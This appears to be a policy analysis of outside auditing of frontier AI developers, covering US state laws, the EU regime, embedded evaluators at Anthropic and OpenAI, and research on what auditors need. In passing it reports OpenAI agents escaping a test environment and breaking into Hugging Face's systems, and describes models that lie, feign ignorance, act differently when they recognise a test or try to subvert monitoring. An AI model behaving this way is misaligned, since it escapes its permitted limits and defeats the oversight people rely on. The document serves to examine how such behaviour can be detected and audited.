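OpenAI will also face an audit under the Digital Services Act, now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT. On the timetable that the first 19 platforms followed, its first audit would be due around January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. The European auditor will look at ChatGPT as a service, and might examine how OpenAI handles illegal content or assesses risks to teenagers' mental health. It would have no obvious reason to examine a model that OpenAI used only internally, although some of the worst risks could arise from internal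 use.

### Auditors inside the laboratories

In December 2026 California lawmakers introduced a stronger proposal, the Assure Act. It would station third-party auditors inside the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). In an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story.

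An auditor who visits once a year may learn in November that a developer skipped a test before a March release, while one who works on site might find out in time to object. Some developers have already let outside assessors in voluntarily. But resident auditors can grow close to the staff they see every day, and they would not be very independent if the developer could dismiss them. Their independence would therefore depend heavily on who appointed and paid them.

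### The measures against the five conditions

These measures are already law or, in the case of the EU code, in use:

| Measure | Who is covered? | Who chooses the outsider? | What does it examine? | Who sees the findings? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developers above the computing and $500 million revenue thresholds | The developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | The public and the state, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
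| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to have an audit | The client, from registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | The client | The auditor can lose its status |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | The developer | What the model can do | Mainly the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| Digital Services Act | ChatGPT, by name | OpenAI | The service's legal duties, including assessing its risks to society | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |

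Both parts of the FRONTIER Act are only proposals:

| Outside body | Who is covered? | Who chooses it? | What does it examine? | Who sees the findings? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance auditor | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Compliance with the developer's framework | The public, with redactions; officials' access is unclear | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
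| Verification organisation | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from licensed bodies | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Officials in full, the public with redactions | The same fines, and possibly an emergency suspension |

The verification organisation comes closest to meeting all five conditions. But every measure lets the company choose who examines it, and studies of other industries suggest that this is one of the most important things to change.

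### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Both American audit mandates depend on people who understand frontier models and have no financial stake in the developers. Many people who understand these models probably learned about them at those companies and may still own shares in them. Developers may struggle to find an auditor if Illinois applies its rules strictly; otherwise, they may hire skilled auditors who don't know what to look for in a frontier model.

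The FRONTIER Act would deal with this by delaying the adequacy assessments until a year after the government licenses an organisation that has capacity to take on a client. It would also require yearly reports to Congress on how many such organisations exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. The delay would keep companies from having to buy bad assessments, but if no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

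This makes California's decision to set standards for auditors before requiring audits look more sensible. New York, by contrast, required audits of hiring software without approving any auditors. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both California laws, called them "a thoughtful and durable framework".

### Would the developers capture their auditors?

A small market also makes capture more likely. If seven developers need an audit and three firms are qualified to do one, a firm with an equal share of the work would lose about two-fifths of its business in this market if one client left because it was too strict. Few other developers could replace that client. The big accounting firms could survive the loss more easily than a small specialist.

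Licensing would exclude the worst auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one. Applicants for licences in California and under the FRONTIER Act would propose their own tests and methods. That lets methods improve faster than legislators could rewrite a statute, but it also lets applicants compete by proposing undemanding tests. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from rival AI companies, along with safety experts. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from easy standards.

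The FRONTIER Act has one good safeguard against lenient verification. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. A lenient organisation would therefore risk its whole business, as long as officials were willing to enforce the rule.

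### Who is liable if an audited model causes a disaster?

Some critics worry that audits will protect companies from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 would have done this directly, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is much better for victims, though judges may still give an audit too much weight, as Edelman found they did with employers' anti-discrimination policies.

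The FRONTIER Act would limit the liability of licensed verification organisations. Victims of a catastrophe could sue one only for death or serious physical injury, not for property damage, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. Developers would not get this protection.

Without protection from liability, auditors might refuse the work or decline to reach conclusions on the riskiest questions, because a disaster that cost billions of dollars could bankrupt almost any of them. But the bill's protection is broad enough to cover even a grossly careless auditor. A cap on damages would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

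### Should states or Congress make the rules?

Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, similarly objected to California's laws, saying that separate state rules would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

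McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that California had to act because Washington is "unable or unwilling to do so". The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against the final version.

OpenAI supported both California laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. Supporting the California laws was a small commitment, because neither requires the company to have an audit. Its call for a national mandate is a larger one, though a single federal law could also spare it from complying with several different state laws.

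The worry about duplication is fair, but the state laws already partly address it. California tells its agency to accept, where practical, existing audits that meet its requirements. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law instead of the state one if the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent. Neither provision would help if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with anything comparable. If that happened before January 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

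## Can outside auditors check a frontier AI developer's claims in practice?

Outside assessors can now test some of what frontier AI developers say about their models, but each developer decides how much access the assessors get. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited outsiders to work inside their companies and examine internal models or records, though no law required them to. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, but not before 2028.

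### What it takes to test a claim

Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent its staff use, and that none has tried to evade the monitors. An auditor could read the monitoring policy and interview the manager who signed it, but this would establish only that the policy exists. To check the claims, the auditor would need logs of what the agents did, the alerts the monitors raised, and a list of everywhere the company runs its models. The auditor would also want to give the model tasks designed to elicit misbehavior and see whether the monitors caught it.

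Testing a finished model shortly before its release would miss much of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a model can cause serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, sometimes long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it tests models for deception and markets itself as an embedded evaluator.

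Auditors can fill some of the gaps with company documents and information from staff. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also provided their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

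An investigation in August 2026 was much more restricted. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. They could study what the main model had done, but they couldn't query it, so they couldn't recreate the situation to see whether it would do the same thing again.

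Outside auditors need expertise to make good use of access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### How much access, data and computing power?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource helps an auditor. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to detect a particular problem in another model. They varied how far the probe's access extended into the model, how many of the model's answers it was given, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

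At first the probe had access only to the model's answer, then also to the numerical scores or word probabilities behind it. It then gained access to the hidden layers, the calculations between the question and the answer, starting with those nearest the answer.

| Auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More answers and a larger probe |
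| Detect when a developer swaps in the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals |
| Tell lies from honest replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer, then more examples |

On the first task, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. Similarly, an auditor of hiring software in New York needs complete records of who applied and who advanced more than they need to see the software's code.

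The second task was to detect cheating. For example, when an auditor asks how a model would treat a certain loan applicant, the company might secretly return the model's answer for a similar applicant who gets the opposite result. A probe's score was how often it ranked a swapped answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes given only the final answer scored about 50%, however large they were and however many answers they used. With full access, the average score rose to about 69%.

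On the third task, training data and access to hidden layers could partly substitute for each other. Without access to any hidden layers, probes trained on 3,000 conversations scored 90%. With access to one, they scored 92% after 100 conversations and 98% after 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

But these lie detectors, which were trained on models following instructions to deceive, worked poorly on lies that arose in other ways, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a dangerous question. Their average score fell from 99% to 67%. More training examples often made this worse, probably because the detectors were learning quirks of the original lies. Even an auditor with excellent access could therefore be confident in a wrong conclusion.

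The study doesn't show how much computing power a frontier audit requires, since its largest probes were tiny compared with a frontier model. It also didn't test the value of internal documents, logs or interviews. Its results do suggest that a law should specify access for each kind of test. In a fairness audit, access to the hidden layers wouldn't make up for having too few records, while an auditor could not have detected the swapped responses from any number of final answers.

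### What could an auditor conclude?

Auditors of European platforms have given opinions on legal duties while refusing to give any assurance on the algorithms. Readers of a frontier AI audit would similarly need to know how much the auditor had checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

The last column of the table applies the levels to an invented claim, that a developer monitors every model it uses internally.

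| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What the auditor might be able to say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information, mainly about a particular system | This model was monitored, if the company's records are right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at the company | The systems and practices we checked support the claim |
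| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | We looked across the company and found no unmonitored model |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The company is not hiding an unmonitored model that matters |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can rule out that a determined developer is hiding something important.

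They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days. A yearly audit report could easily describe safeguards that the company replaced months ago. They recommend continuous automated checks on the parts that change quickly, with occasional deeper reviews of those that change more slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions.

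Their proposal would create a lot of work for evaluators, and several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. But they also propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, which an organisation seeking easy business would be unlikely to want.

### Independent software and independent records

An auditor with no ties to a developer may still depend on its technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit separately, from 0 to 3, on who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit.

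Shared components matter because auditors may use AI to read more logs than people could. If the auditor's AI comes from the same model family as the developer's, both may miss the same faults. When each misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults escape both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% escape both. With a perfect correlation, 10% do, and the second auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and hiring more can't raise that above two.

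The evidence scale has these grades:

- 0: the AI agent's own account of what it did
- 1: logs that the agent can't alter but the company can
- 2: records that an outside witness has registered, so that nobody can change them later without detection
- 3: records created inside protected hardware, so that nobody can fabricate them in the first place

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent, one that uses a second agent from the same family and company-controlled logs, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from real audits. They also point out that an authentic record can be incomplete. A developer could register the results of 40 safety tests with an outside witness and leave out the 41st.

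An evaluator that works inside a company and relies on the company's logs gets at most a 1 overall on this scale. That seems too harsh, because the company's own staff could get the same grade from the same logs, even though most readers would trust the outside evaluator more. Reporting all three grades is more informative than reporting only the lowest.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started.

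At Anthropic, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors, Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

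METR's first large assessments after the announcement came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

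The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public could not check most of its reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a serious reason, since it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. However, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

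For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than redacting only the preset categories it described in October. METR may have done the work under a separate agreement. Either way, "employee-like access" does not give an evaluator the right to publish what it sees.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued before the access began that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR has close social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these staff. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

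### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and many safety researchers told NPR (2026) that the programme fell far short.

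| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
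| Company's power over the report | Redactions in preset categories, but no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, for example to fix a security flaw first. The assessors are allowed to tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

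Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. If its staff found that an unreleased model regularly deceived people, they could not tell the public. They could include the finding in the complete report, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

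METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

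Payment also varies. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors in 2025, whatever they found, and some declined, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Anthropic has a much larger commercial arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, which will also evaluate its models. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The investment could help with the shortage of evaluators, but Accenture would have a lot to lose by falling out with Anthropic.

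Money may be less of a problem for METR, which reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It probably doesn't need a fee from any one developer, but it still needs developers to give it access.

### What may employees tell an evaluator?

Apollo Research can talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off its monitoring for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it can verify it from the logs, but otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, though perhaps not what it was. The rule prevents a careless remark from becoming an official finding, but it also gives OpenAI control over unverified testimony about its own mistakes.

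Employees may also worry about losing their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

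The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public doesn't have the evidence to decide who is right. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the case as proof that self-policing is dangerous, but that conclusion depends on the researchers' account. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators unless they know exactly what they may disclose. A law could protect anyone who answers an auditor's questions honestly. Companies could help sooner by writing down which topics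 employees may discuss without asking permission.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and some behave differently as a result. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model cuts corners on 20% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten. In 100 tests, it would recognise 90 and cut corners in about two of the other ten, so the auditor would report a rate of about 2% instead of 20%.

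A bad result is still informative, since a model has little reason to behave worse when it is being tested. To learn more from good results, auditors can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, or look inside the model. None of these methods is reliable by itself. A model may not write down its suspicion, and the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained often failed on unfamiliar lies.

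It is harder for a model to fake good behavior in records of its everyday work than in a test, because a model that treated every task as a test would have to behave well all the time. This is a strong argument for letting auditors see how a company uses its models internally. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes checking whether models have tried to subvert controls in internal use. An auditor with access only to the public version of a model could not check this.

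### Will voluntary access lead to better mandatory audits?

Evaluators have gained practice and better terms through voluntary access. In November 2025, OpenAI's standard contract required its written approval before an assessor published anything. A year later, Apollo had the right to publish unfavourable findings and to explain what OpenAI had removed. Lawmakers writing an audit mandate can now copy specific clauses, such as Transluce's list of refused requests.

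The companies still choose the evaluators and the terms, and they can change both. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who comes in and decides whether to grant them more access. Regulators may also come to accept the companies' terms as normal because everyone uses them, much as American courts came to accept employers' own anti-discrimination procedures. A right to redact any non-public information may be tolerable in a pilot, but it would badly weaken a legal duty to be audited.

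*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, examines how California should carry out SB 53, its law on frontier AI frameworks. The law relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and on government bodies to check what the developers say. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI. Some contributors have ties to the AI industry. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works for Transluce.

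So far, California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on verifying their claims. As Goyal and colleagues point out, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. The state therefore depended on a voluntary investigation in which OpenAI limited the time, the questions and access to the model.

Voluntary assessments can teach evaluators which records and tests are useful before a law requires them, but they are a poor model for who should have power over the audit. A law could still let the developer withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public, but give a regulator the complete report and the evidence behind it. It could also stop the developer from withdrawing an auditor's access without the regulator's consent. If such a law had applied to METR's November assessment, officials could have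 examined the evidence that Anthropic removed and asked another expert to interpret it.
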